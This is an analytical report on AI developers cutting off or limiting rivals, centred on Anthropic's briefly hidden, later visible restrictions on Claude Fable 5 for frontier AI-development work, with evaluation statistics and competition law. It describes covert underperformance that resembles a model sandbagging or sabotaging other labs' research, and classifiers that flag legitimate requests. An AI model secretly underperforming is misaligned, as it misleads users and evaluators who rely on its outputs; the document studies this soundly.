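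Even when programmers use their own API keys, though, Cursor's software still handles the outputs. If a programmer asks an OpenAI model to repair a function, Cursor displays the answer and inserts it into the code, whoever pays for the request. Own-key access would therefore not have removed the danger OpenAI described, that SpaceX would misuse what passed through the product. It would have reduced the volume of outputs, because many users would not have bothered to set up a separate account. The people most likely to drop out are those on free plans, who have the least money to spend on API requests and are not obviously the most likely to copy a model.

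### Whether a contract can replace a cut-off

OpenAI said in August that it typically relies on custom contracts with large partners, and that Musk's companies had a record of breaking contracts. It still signed such a contract in December. A new promise from a company OpenAI distrusted can't have been enough on its own, which is presumably why OpenAI also mentioned technical progress.

A rough calculation shows why technical measures matter. Suppose a customer would gain G by secretly training on the outputs, the supplier would catch it with probability p, and the customer would then lose L in damages and lost business. Copying is a bad bet if:

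p · L > G

Suppose copying is worth $50 million to a customer. If the supplier has a 20% chance of noticing, the penalty has to exceed $250 million to deter it. If the chance is 80%, the penalty has to exceed only $62.5 million. Anthropic's standard terms limit damages for an ordinary breach to one year's fees, which for many customers would be far too little in either case. A custom contract can raise the limit and give the supplier ways to find out what the customer is doing.

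A contract with a company like Cursor could require it to store the outputs of another developer's models where the staff who train its own models can't open them, and to delete them after a fixed time. An outside auditor could check the access records each month. The records would show whether an engineer had copied 50,000 coding sessions into a training set. Without them, the supplier would have to guess whether this had happened from how the next Grok model writes code. Whether the December agreement contains such terms is not public.

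The supplier can also threaten to stop supply, but that threat is weaker against a customer with alternatives. Constantin argued in August that OpenAI had less leverage than it seemed, since Cursor already offered Grok 4.5 on every plan. Anthropic's offer of more capacity for Claude weakened OpenAI's leverage further. But SpaceX agreed to new protections, so it must have seen some value in having OpenAI's models.

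The Cursor case shows that a supplier can accept a contract instead of cutting off a company, even when the supplier has publicly called the company's owner untrustworthy. It is much too early to know whether the contract will prevent copying. OpenAI may also have wanted the sales badly enough to accept more risk than it did in August.

Contracts of this kind suit large customers. OpenAI and SpaceX took about three months to negotiate one, and a start-up with ten employees has neither the lawyers nor the bargaining power to do the same. For small customers, a supplier could publish standard safeguards in advance and promise to keep supplying any customer that accepts them, regardless of who buys that customer. Windsurf said it had been willing to pay for Claude throughout. Under such terms, it could also have offered to keep Claude's outputs away from OpenAI, and Anthropic would have had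 to explain why that was not enough.

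## Limiting AI-development work for every user: the Claude Fable case

A developer worried about rivals can keep selling to everyone but make the model less useful, for every user, for building AI. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It first meant to hide the limits from affected users, but dropped the plan after two days of protest.

Limiting AI-development work has some advantages over excluding a company. The developer doesn't need to know who owns a customer, so a company like Windsurf would keep its access despite rumours of a takeover. A rival's engineers could still use the model to draft emails or test the model's honesty. But the limit also affects people who aren't competitors, such as a doctoral student who studies why large training runs fail.

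### The hidden limits of 9 June

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Mythos only to vetted partners and released Fable to the public with extra safeguards. Most of these safeguards were visible to users. If a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or distillation, Anthropic told the user and had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead.

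Anthropic disclosed a different kind of safeguard on page 13 of the system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's tests and safeguards. It applied to requests for help with "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines (the software for the first and largest stage of training), systems that spread training across many chips, and chip design. Fable would still answer these requests, but less effectively, and the user would get no notice.

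Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The burden on those few customers may be heavy. If they sent an average amount of traffic, they would account for at most 0.1% of the total, and the limits would affect roughly 30% or more of their requests. If they were ten times as active as the average customer, the share would be about 3%.

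The passage named three methods without explaining them. They are all standard techniques, though how Anthropic combined them is not public.

Prompt modification changes the request before the model reads it. A program could add an instruction such as "give only general advice", and the user would still see the original question.

Steering vectors change the model's internal calculations while it writes. At each step, the model represents the text as a long list of numbers, h. A developer can record these numbers while the model writes expert advice and again while it writes vague advice, and subtract the first average from the second. The difference, v, is the steering vector. Adding some of it pushes the model towards vagueness:

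h′ = h + c · v

The constant c sets how hard the push is. Nothing in the user's prompt changes, and the answer can still be fluent.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small add-on and leaves the original model as it was. In one common version, a large table of the model's numbers, W, gets a correction made from two thin tables, B and A:

W′ = W + B · A

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold about 65,500, or 0.4% as many. A developer could train such an add-on to weaken the model's help with AI development and switch it on only for requests that a classifier flags.

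### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic said its terms already forbid using Claude to develop competing models, and argued that a technical limit "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". This is reasonable as a point about enforcement, because a limit built into the product also affects a company that signs up under a false name.

But the limit doesn't match the contract closely. A university that writes distributed training software for a public research model is doing the kind of work Anthropic listed, even though it may not be competing with Anthropic. A company that uses Fable to build a rival coding assistant may breach the contract without asking about pretraining.

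Anthropic also gave a safety reason in its *System Card* (2026), as revised on 11 June. It said it was concerned about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it remained uncertain how severe this risk was. The evidence that models speed up AI development has become stronger since then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, noted that METR estimated in November that AI was accelerating research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3.

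This supports the claim that access to such a model matters, but it fits the commercial motive equally well, because Anthropic's own researchers keep the full benefit. The limit also made no exception for developers whose safeguards are as good as Anthropic's. In one heading of the system card, Anthropic calls the measures "our competitive use safeguards", which suggests that it saw them partly as protection against competitors. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* also took the likely targets to be rivals, especially Chinese ones.

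### The protest

Critics objected much more to the secrecy than to the restriction. Nathan Lambert of Ai2 called the announcement "appalling", and Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile". As Fortune (2026) summarised the complaint, a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user it won't.

Jonathon Ready, who runs a small travel start-up, trained a custom model to rank search results in the company's app. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026) writes that a developer who gets bad advice on such a project can't tell whether the model was confused, the problem has no solution, or a hidden policy has taken effect. Ready adds that small companies now routinely fine-tune the kind of model that counted as frontier research five years ago, so the group that a vague rule might catch keeps growing.

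Anthropic says its classifiers are aimed narrowly and should leave the vast majority of AI development and research alone, so a search ranker for a travel app was probably never a target. However, Ready had no way to check this. The hidden limits may have weakened very few answers, but every Fable customer who worked on AI now had a reason to suspect them when an answer was bad. Suppose a start-up asks 1,000 questions about training its model, and Fable gets 100 wrong for ordinary reasons. If a hidden limit spoils ten more, the start-up has 110 bad answers and cannot tell which ten were caused by the limit.

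Safety researchers also worried that the limits could affect their own work. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* acknowledges that Anthropic's target was narrower than AI research as a whole, but argues that the line between frontier development and other research, including much technical safety work, is extremely blurry. For example, a team studying whether a new training method makes a model more honest may have to modify a large training system, and a classifier would be given the same code whether the aim was honesty or a better product. The essay adds that Anthropic's earlier filters often flagged harmless requests.

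Hidden limits would also make one kind of AI misbehaviour harder to spot. In the same system card, Anthropic assessed the risk that Claude might undermine research at other AI companies against Anthropic's wishes. A sign of this would be poor work on training code from a model that can do better, and a hidden limit deliberately produces the same sign. An engineer at another company who noticed it could not tell whether Anthropic had weakened the model or the model was misbehaving. Anthropic apparently saw some connection, because its original assessment of this risk had a footnote about the alignment of models under the hidden limits. It removed the footnote once the limits became visible.

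### What Anthropic withdrew and what it kept

Anthropic had reversed the policy by the morning of 11 June, when *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026) reported the change. According to Tech Jack Solutions, Anthropic admitted to WIRED that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

It withdrew the secrecy and the weakened answers, but it kept the restriction. The revised card gives the same three examples of forbidden work. When a classifier flags such a request, Fable now behaves as it does for cybersecurity and biology, and what happens next depends on how the customer reaches the model:

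| Where the request comes from | What happens to a flagged request | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's website and apps | The latest Opus model answers (Opus 4.8 in June) | A notice names the model |
| The API, by default | Anthropic blocks it | The response gives a category of reason |
| The API, if the customer opts in | A designated older model answers | The response records the switch |
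| Some other Claude interfaces | The latest Opus model answers, and the customer can't turn this off | A separate event records the switch |

Anthropic also said it had favoured broad coverage over precision to launch Fable sooner, and would improve the precision later. This means it expected the classifiers to flag some legitimate requests. These errors are easier to defend when users can see that their requests have been flagged, because they can complain or ask another model.

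Few people outside Anthropic could study either version that month. A US government export-control directive stopped access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, and Anthropic later restored access. The hidden limits had lasted about two days, so there is little evidence of how much worse they made Fable's answers or how many people they affected by mistake. The 0.03% is Anthropic's estimate, and nobody else had the data to check it.

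Some later reports get this history wrong. On 27 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* described the hidden limits in the present tense, based on the card of 9 June, although Anthropic had replaced them more than five months earlier. Tech Jack Solutions correctly reports the reversal but says that Fable had been silently switching to Opus 4.8 before it. According to the original card, Fable would not switch to another model. The difference matters to anyone who used Fable on those two days, because an answer from Opus 4.8 would have been a slightly older model's genuine attempt rather than a deliberately weakened answer.

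### Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, advertises the model for ordinary machine-learning research, including ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time to see what each contributes).

The page describes visible safeguards for two subjects. In most Claude applications, Opus 4.8 answers flagged questions about cybersecurity and Opus 5 answers those about biology. The page doesn't mention frontier AI development. Mowshowitz, who reviewed the new system card, wrote that Mythos 5.2 differs from Fable 5.2 only in having more permissive safeguards, "primarily in biology and cybersecurity". Both are weak evidence about whether the June restriction is still in force, because a product page covers only the main points and "primarily" allows for other differences.

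Security and life-science teams whose work triggers the safeguards can apply to Anthropic for adjusted ones. Anthropic's page lists no such programme for people who study how AI models are trained, although a safety researcher flagged by the June classifiers would have needed one just as much.

### How much the limits cost a rival

When Fable hands a request to an Opus model, a rival still gets good help, so it loses only the difference between the two models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives a rough idea of that difference. METR randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

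Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, so the gap between Fable and its substitute was probably smaller than this. But this was a pilot with a single task, and speeding up a fine-tuning script is much easier than building a system for pretraining. If the true factor were 1.5, a job that takes six weeks with Fable would take nine with Opus. That delay would be noticeable but would not stop a rival, particularly since the rival could also use another company's model.

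Hidden limits could in theory slow a rival more than visible ones. If its engineers trust a weakened answer, they may spend days on a faulty design, whereas after a refusal they look elsewhere within a minute. A rival that sees a refusal also knows that a classifier has caught it, so it can keep rewording the request or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces until it gets an answer.

But a large rival can test for hidden limits. It could collect 200 old bugs with known fixes from its own training code and measure how often Fable repairs them compared with equally hard bugs in unrelated software. A lower repair rate on the training code would soon show that something was wrong. A start-up like Ready's lacks the bugs and the time to run this test. Hidden limits therefore work best on small companies and university groups, which are the least likely to be building a frontier model.

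Anthropic would lose information too, because users wrongly restricted by hidden limits wouldn't know to report the mistake. Users who see a notice can report that it was a mistake, which helps a developer correct its classifiers.

### What an evaluator can still measure

Suppose an evaluator gives Fable 100 tasks, of which a classifier flags 20 as frontier AI development. Without limits, Fable would solve 80% of both kinds. Opus would solve half of the flagged tasks, and a secretly weakened Fable 40%. (All of these numbers are invented.)

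| Treatment of the 20 flagged tasks | Tasks solved out of 100 | What the evaluator can report |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 80 | Fable's full ability |
| Visible refusal | 64 | 64 of the 80 tasks that Fable attempted, and 20 refusals |
| Visible fallback | 74 | 64 of 80 for Fable, and 10 of 20 for Opus |
| Hidden limit | 72 | 72 of 100, which looks like Fable's full ability |

The visible fallback and the hidden limit produce almost the same total, but after a visible fallback the evaluator can separate the two models' answers and see that Fable solved 80% of what it attempted. Under a hidden limit, she publishes a score that is eight points too low and has no reason to doubt it.

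Visible limits still made real evaluations harder. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. Most evaluators used the API, where they got a refusal instead and had to either retry on Opus or count a failure. Some tried to measure Fable alone, while others measured what a customer would get, including refusals. Both approaches are sensible, but their scores aren't comparable.

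Hidden limits matter more when an evaluator is measuring how dangerous a model is. METR tests whether models can automate AI research, using tasks close to the work that Anthropic restricted. If a hidden limit lowered the scores, METR could conclude that a model is safer than it is. METR's predeployment tests in June avoided this problem because they used Mythos 5, without Fable's safeguards (METR, 2026). But most outside evaluators can't get Mythos, and METR also tests models that anyone can buy. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's results on public models. The paper's full title includes the claim that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

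An evaluator of a public model therefore has to rule out two other explanations for a low score before she blames a lack of ability. Refusals are easy to count if the API labels them. Covert underperformance is much harder to find. The most direct check is to run the same tasks on the restricted and unrestricted versions and compare the results, but small effects need a lot of tasks. If the two versions solve shares p₁ and p₂ of n tasks each, the standard error of the difference (its typical random fluctuation) is:

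SE = √( (p₁ · (1 − p₁) + p₂ · (1 − p₂)) / n )

METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June. Suppose an unrestricted model solves 60% of such tasks and a hidden limit cuts this to 50%. If each version tries 38 tasks once, the standard error of the difference between them is about 11 percentage points, which is larger than the 10-point drop. An evaluator would need about 385 tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. Repeating attempts and carefully matching tasks can reduce that number, but hard research tasks are expensive to write and can take a model many hours.

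Comparisons between generations of models are open to the same error. In November, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 substantially more capable than Fable 5.1, based mainly on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun task and on information from Anthropic. The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, so it is a form of AI development. If a safeguard had limited Fable 5.1 on such a task, the difference between the models would look larger than it was. METR can ask Anthropic whether that happened, but an evaluator without an agreement with Anthropic has to rely on what the API reports.

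A developer could also limit an ability during training, for instance by leaving out examples of frontier AI work, so that the model never becomes very good at that work. This doesn't deceive testers, because a low score reflects the model's actual ability. No classifier has to judge each request, so users aren't flagged by mistake. But the developer can't easily restore the ability for a safety researcher who needs it, and may have to train a separate model for its own staff. An outsider who compared two public versions of the model would find no difference, since both would lack the ability, and might wrongly conclude that the developer has nothing stronger in-house.

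For an ordinary user, a visible fallback is usually the best of these choices, because the work continues and the user knows which model answered. For an evaluator, a labelled refusal is better, because it keeps another model's answers out of the results. Anthropic's revised design gives both groups roughly the right default, except on interfaces where a customer can't turn the fallback off. A hidden limit gives the developer at most a temporary advantage over a capable rival, but it means nobody outside the company can fully trust measurements of how well the model does AI-development work.

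## What competition law says about refusing to supply a rival

Competition law rarely requires a company to supply its rivals, so Anthropic restricted Fable and cut off Windsurf without asking a regulator. Refusing to supply a rival, which lawyers call a refusal to deal, is almost always lawful in the United States. The European Union is stricter, but only with companies that dominate their markets. A developer whose models compete with several similar ones probably doesn't dominate its market.

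### The American exception

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids companies from monopolising a market. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court recognised that a business may choose its customers as long as it isn't trying to create or maintain a monopoly. Most companies therefore never have to justify a refusal under this section.

*Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985) is the best-known refusal-to-supply case that a rival has won. One company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and for years had sold a joint ticket with Highlands, which owned the fourth. The larger company then demanded a larger share of the revenue, ended the joint ticket when Highlands refused, and would not sell Highlands its lift tickets even at full retail price. Highlands' market share fell from about 20% to 11% in four years. The Supreme Court upheld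 a verdict against the larger company, which had given up sales and customers' goodwill to hurt a smaller rival.

The Court has kept this exception narrow. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a telephone customer complained that Verizon was slow to give rivals access to its network. Verizon sold that access only because a 1996 law required it to. The Court rejected the claim and placed *Aspen* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. It worried that forced sharing would discourage investment and leave judges to set prices and terms. Lower courts have since generally asked whether a monopolist ended a voluntary, profitable relationship, giving up short-term profit solely to exclude the rival.

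In 2021, a federal judge in Washington applied these rules to an API. Facebook let outside apps connect to its service but barred apps that copied its main features. The judge held that even a monopolist could have a general policy of refusing API access to competitors. Withdrawing access from particular apps might be unlawful, but Facebook had done that in 2013, too long ago for the court order the government wanted. A competing-model clause resembles Facebook's policy, so an American challenge to the clause itself would probably fail, though a company that lost its existing access would have a slightly better chance of challenging that decision.

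### The European test

Article 102 of the EU's main treaty forbids a company to abuse a dominant position. *Bronner* (1998) shows how hard it can be to prove that a refusal to supply is an abuse. Oscar Bronner published a small Austrian newspaper and wanted a much larger publisher to deliver it through the only nationwide home-delivery service for newspapers. The Court of Justice held that the refusal would be an abuse only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from Bronner, it had no objective justification, and the service was indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute. Bronner could use the post, shops and kiosks, which the Court counted as substitutes even though they were worse. Skadden's *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms* (2025) explains that the Court set these strict conditions to protect property, freedom of contract and the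 incentive to invest.

The Android Auto judgment of February 2025 limits the indispensability test. Enel, an Italian energy company, had an app for finding and booking charging stations, and asked Google to make it work with Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused. Google Maps did not show charging stations at the time, but Clifford Chance (2025) noted that it could have added them, so the two apps were potential competitors. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million.

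The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) that a dominant company's refusal to give an app access to its platform can be abusive even if the platform is not indispensable. It is enough that the company built the platform for others to use and that access would make the app more attractive to consumers. The refusal may be abusive even if the excluded company and its competitors keep growing. Google could still justify a refusal if access would endanger the platform's security or be technically impossible. Italy's highest administrative court later confirmed the abuse but ordered the competition authority to recalculate the fine, according to Conventus Law's *The Administrative Court of Appeal has confirmed the AGCM's decision*.

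The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty*, adopted in September 2026, build on this distinction. *Bronner* applies to an input that a company developed solely for its own use. More general rules apply if the company developed the input for others, or if it disrupts supply to an existing customer that competes with it and has behaved normally. The guidelines do not bind the courts. The law firm Freshfields complains that they emphasise rulings that make enforcement easier and do not summarise the law neutrally.

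A model sold through an API falls more naturally under the general rules, because the developer built the service for customers. A model the developer uses only internally would fall under *Bronner*. Mythos, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners, is harder to classify.

### Testing a developer's cut-off

A rival must first show that the developer is dominant. Except in unusual circumstances, the European Commission treats a sustained market share of 50% or more as evidence of dominance in itself. It considers dominance generally unlikely below 40%. It also accepts that high shares can be short-lived in fast-growing markets with rapid innovation. American courts usually look for a larger share than European courts do before finding monopoly power.

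Whether a developer counts as dominant depends on how one defines the market. Suppose a developer receives 30% of all spending on model APIs but 55% of spending on models for coding (invented figures). It looks dominant only if coding models are a separate market, which they may not be if programmers readily switch to general-purpose models.

Substitutes are an even greater problem for a rival that relies on *Bronner*, because even a less advantageous one normally defeats the claim. Windsurf, OpenAI and Cursor all had other models to use. As long as several comparable models are on sale, a rival can rarely argue that it needs a particular one to stay in business. It doesn't have to show this under the more general European rules, but good alternatives still make the cut-off less likely to harm competition.

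Having been supplied before helps a rival's case in both the United States and Europe, but in the United States the rival must also show that the developer gave up profit by stopping. Suppose a start-up pays $10 million a year for computing capacity that costs the developer $6 million to provide. Dropping the start-up appears to cost the developer $4 million a year. But if capacity is scarce and another customer will pay the same price, the developer loses nothing. Windsurf said it was willing to pay, much as Highlands was, but Anthropic's shortage of capacity would have been a good answer if Anthropic could prove it.

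A dominant developer would also need a good reason for the cut-off. In Europe it must prove this, and neither vague claims nor its own commercial interests are enough. It may protect itself against unfair competition and keep its service secure. It may also argue that the restriction prevents free-riding or lets it recover an investment, if consumers benefit enough to outweigh the harm to competition. Evidence that a customer had trained a rival model on the developer's outputs would therefore help. So would evidence that less restrictive measures, such as an audit, would not have worked.

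European competition law limits the argument that copies are unsafe. In *Hilti* (1991), a maker of nail guns tried to justify excluding rivals' nails by saying that the nails were dangerous. The court held that it is not a dominant company's role to remove products from the market because it considers them unsafe. The European Commission accepts safety as a justification if the objective is genuine and objectively defined, for example in legislation or official standards. A dominant developer that refused to supply rivals because it distrusted their safeguards would therefore need a justification beyond its own opinion of those safeguards.

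None of the suppliers in the three cut-offs was clearly dominant. The table shows how their reasons might have been judged in Europe if the suppliers had been dominant.

| Company cut off | Alternatives | Supplier's reason | Likely strength of the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf | Gemini; limited Claude capacity from other hosts | A possible sale to OpenAI; scarce capacity | Weak for the sale; better for capacity, with proof |
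| OpenAI | Its own models | Breach of Anthropic's terms | Good if staff used Claude to build GPT-5; weak for comparisons alone |
| Cursor | Claude and Grok 4.5 | Fear that SpaceX would break OpenAI's terms | Moderate, but the later agreement suggests that a cut-off was unnecessary |

These answers would change if one developer stayed far ahead for several years and customers could not easily leave. Hetzscholdt notes that a company switching models may already have to rebuild the connections to its software tools as well as test the replacement. The EU also recognises collective dominance, which several developers could hold if they tacitly coordinated their policies, could monitor one another and punish any developer that departed from them, and faced no outside competitor or customer strong enough to disrupt the arrangement.

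Substitutes are much less useful to an evaluator, because testing Gemini doesn't reveal Claude's faults. But competition law protects competition in a market, and a university that publishes its findings for free usually isn't competing with anyone. A company that sells safety tests could argue that access to Claude is indispensable to its business. It would still have to show that Anthropic is dominant, and competition among models would probably defeat that claim too.

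### WhatsApp and the Commission's urgent order

The closest live European case concerns access to customers rather than to a model. On 15 October 2025, Meta barred general-purpose AI assistants from the interface that businesses use to connect to WhatsApp, leaving only its own Meta AI. In March 2026, it let rivals return for a fee. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said the fee was so high that it was "not economically sustainable for competitors" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

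On 9 June 2026, the European Commission gave Meta five working days to restore free access to WhatsApp on the old terms. The Commission's announcement, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), says that Meta appears to dominate consumer messaging in Europe and to have abused that position by closing infrastructure that it had built for others and previously opened to them. Interim measures require only a provisional finding of abuse and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm. The order lasts until the Commission decides the case, or until June 2029 at the latest.

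Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and said it let some of the world's largest companies use a paid product for free. Meta appealed in August, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May. The Commission published its full decision on the order in October. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them.

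Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* stresses that withdrawing access is easier to challenge than refusing it from the start, but predicts that the final decision will depend on whether WhatsApp is indispensable. The Android Auto judgment suggests that the Commission may not have to prove indispensability, though the courts have not yet settled how widely the judgment applies. The courts could also reject the order itself, as they did in 2001 when they suspended interim measures against the data company IMS Health.

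This case is of limited help to a company like Windsurf, because Meta's apparent dominance comes from WhatsApp, not its AI. A developer that also controls a messaging service or a phone operating system faces more legal risk than one that only sells models. Google is in a similar position with Android. In July 2026, the Commission used a different law, the Digital Markets Act, to order Google to give rival assistants equal access to Android features. Google must make most of the changes by August 2027, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*.

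In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could limit other developers' access to computing power, make it harder for the AI partners to change cloud provider, and give the cloud companies sensitive information. The staff did not find that any of the companies had broken the law. None of the three cut-offs seems to have led to a public competition complaint, so no court has ruled on whether a developer must keep selling a model to a rival.

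### Customers who leave and customers who are dropped

As Constantin noted, the EU's cloud-switching rules did not protect Cursor. The rules are part of the Data Act and have applied since September 2025. They let a customer leave a cloud provider with no more than two months' notice. The provider must then help move the customer's data, normally within 30 days, and keep the service running in the meantime.

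Legislators wrote these rules to stop providers from trapping customers, so the duties begin when a customer asks to switch. The rules don't oblige a provider to renew a contract or continue it indefinitely. It is also unclear whether every model API counts as a cloud service under the Act. Even when an API does count, the customer can take its own files and settings but not the model.

Another part of the Data Act may help a little. If a supplier imposes a standard contract on another business, the Act presumes that certain terms are unfair, including terms on data that let the supplier terminate at unreasonably short notice. Whether the notice is unreasonably short depends partly on whether the customer can find a comparable service, and the supplier can still terminate quickly on serious grounds. A customer given less than a week's notice could try this argument, but the supplier would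 reply that the dispute is about access to a model, not data.

### When developers act together

Developers face more legal risk if they agree to exclude a company than if each decides alone. Section 1 of the Sherman Act and Article 101 of the EU treaty cover agreements between companies, even if none of them is dominant. If Anthropic drops a start-up, the start-up can go to OpenAI or Google, but not if all three have agreed to refuse it.

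Fear of copying does not excuse such an agreement. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), American dress designers agreed not to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held the boycott unlawful and said it would have been unlawful even if copying designs had been illegal. Courts now examine some joint refusals more flexibly, especially if the group lacks market power, but leading AI developers could not safely rely on that.

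Sharing indicators of distillation differs from a boycott as long as each company decides for itself what to do with them. Suppose Anthropic tells OpenAI that a group of network addresses took part in a distillation campaign. OpenAI checks its own logs, finds only ordinary coding requests from those addresses, and keeps the customer. The companies have exchanged evidence without agreeing to exclude anyone. If they had promised to close every account on a shared list, they would have come much closer to a boycott.

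In 2014, the US Department of Justice and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because the information is usually technical and doesn't reveal prices or business plans. Developers can stay close to that guidance by sharing addresses and attack patterns but not prices, sales or plans for particular customers. They should also record their own reasons for each ban.

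The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts exchanges of cyber-threat indicators from US antitrust law, but its definition of a threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. Information about a technique for extracting a model's hidden reasoning therefore fits the exemption better than a report that a customer is openly training a small model on outputs. The law has an expiry date, and Congress has recently renewed it for short periods, so developers would need to check that it is still in force.

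### Government action against distillation

The US government has coordinated federal agencies on distillation, according to *Why Hiding Chain-of-Thought Alone Doesn't Stop Distillation Attacks* (Smirnov, 2026). *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported in September that China had threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

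A binding government order can oblige a developer to refuse a customer, as the June export-control directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did, but government concern alone does not. Article 102 does not apply to conduct that legislation forces on a company. That rule developed in cases about regulation within Europe, however, and an American order might carry less weight there. Anthropic describes its refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies as its own policy. If Anthropic were dominant in Europe, it would have to justify any part of that policy that the law did not require.

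Official encouragement would not make a joint boycott legally safe in the United States either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that government officials had known of and approved their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that tacit approval gave them no immunity. Developers that want to jointly exclude a company would need an exemption from Congress or a government order that binds each of them separately.

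## Researchers with a conflict of interest

The law rarely obliges a developer to give anyone access to its models, so a developer can turn away a researcher just because she also works for a rival. It may fear that her ties will bias her findings, making them too harsh or too kind, or that a rival will learn something confidential through her.

Bias and leaks are separate risks, and either can occur without the other. A professor who owns shares in Anthropic and tests Claude through an ordinary API account has no secrets to leak, but he gains if the results look good. A security tester who spends three months inside Anthropic and then moves to Google may have reported every fault honestly, but she now knows things that Google would like to know.

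### Bias in the developer's favour

Developers have little reason to screen researchers for ties to the company itself, but these ties can bias findings as much as ties to a rival. The evidence on this is much better in medicine than in AI. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) compares the funding of AI evaluators with that of drug research, and links to a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues. The review found that drug and device studies reached favourable conclusions about 1.3 times as often when the manufacturer sponsored them. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the gap, so a careful reader of a single study might notice nothing wrong.

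Funding from a competitor tends to bias research against a product. In 2006, Heres and colleagues examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. In 90% of the trials sponsored by a manufacturer, the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug, so whether a drug did better or worse than its rival could depend on which company paid for the trial.

Drug companies often design the trials they pay for, which gives them more influence than a developer gets from giving researchers a few free API credits. Nobody seems to have compared the results of AI evaluations by who funded them, so the size of the funding effect is unknown. Still, there is no obvious reason why a rival's money would distort an AI evaluation but the developer's own would not.

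### FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over a developer's funding concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The research group Epoch AI released it in November 2024 and kept most of the problems private so that developers could not train on them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch revised its paper the same day to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

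Some of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know that OpenAI was paying. In January 2025, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see most of them with their solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them.

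When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. But OpenAI could study a test that its rivals could not see, and for six weeks readers did not know to treat the benchmark with extra care. An evaluator should refuse any contract that forbids it to name its funder.

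### The ties to ask about

A researcher's current job is the obvious conflict of interest to check. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's December 2025 standard, includes a question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman gives examples of ties that a truthful "No" can leave out. One member of the METR team at Anthropic this autumn was discussing a job with the company. Someone who had recently left OpenAI worked on METR's risk report about four developers, including OpenAI. A Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o had a co-author who had earlier consulted for OpenAI.

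None of this shows that the findings were wrong, and Bak-Coleman's information about the job talks comes from METR's own disclosures. But a checklist should cover interests from the recent past and the near future. The journal PNAS, for example, asks authors about interests from the 48 months before they submit a paper. An evaluator should also have to report any job talks that begin during the project.

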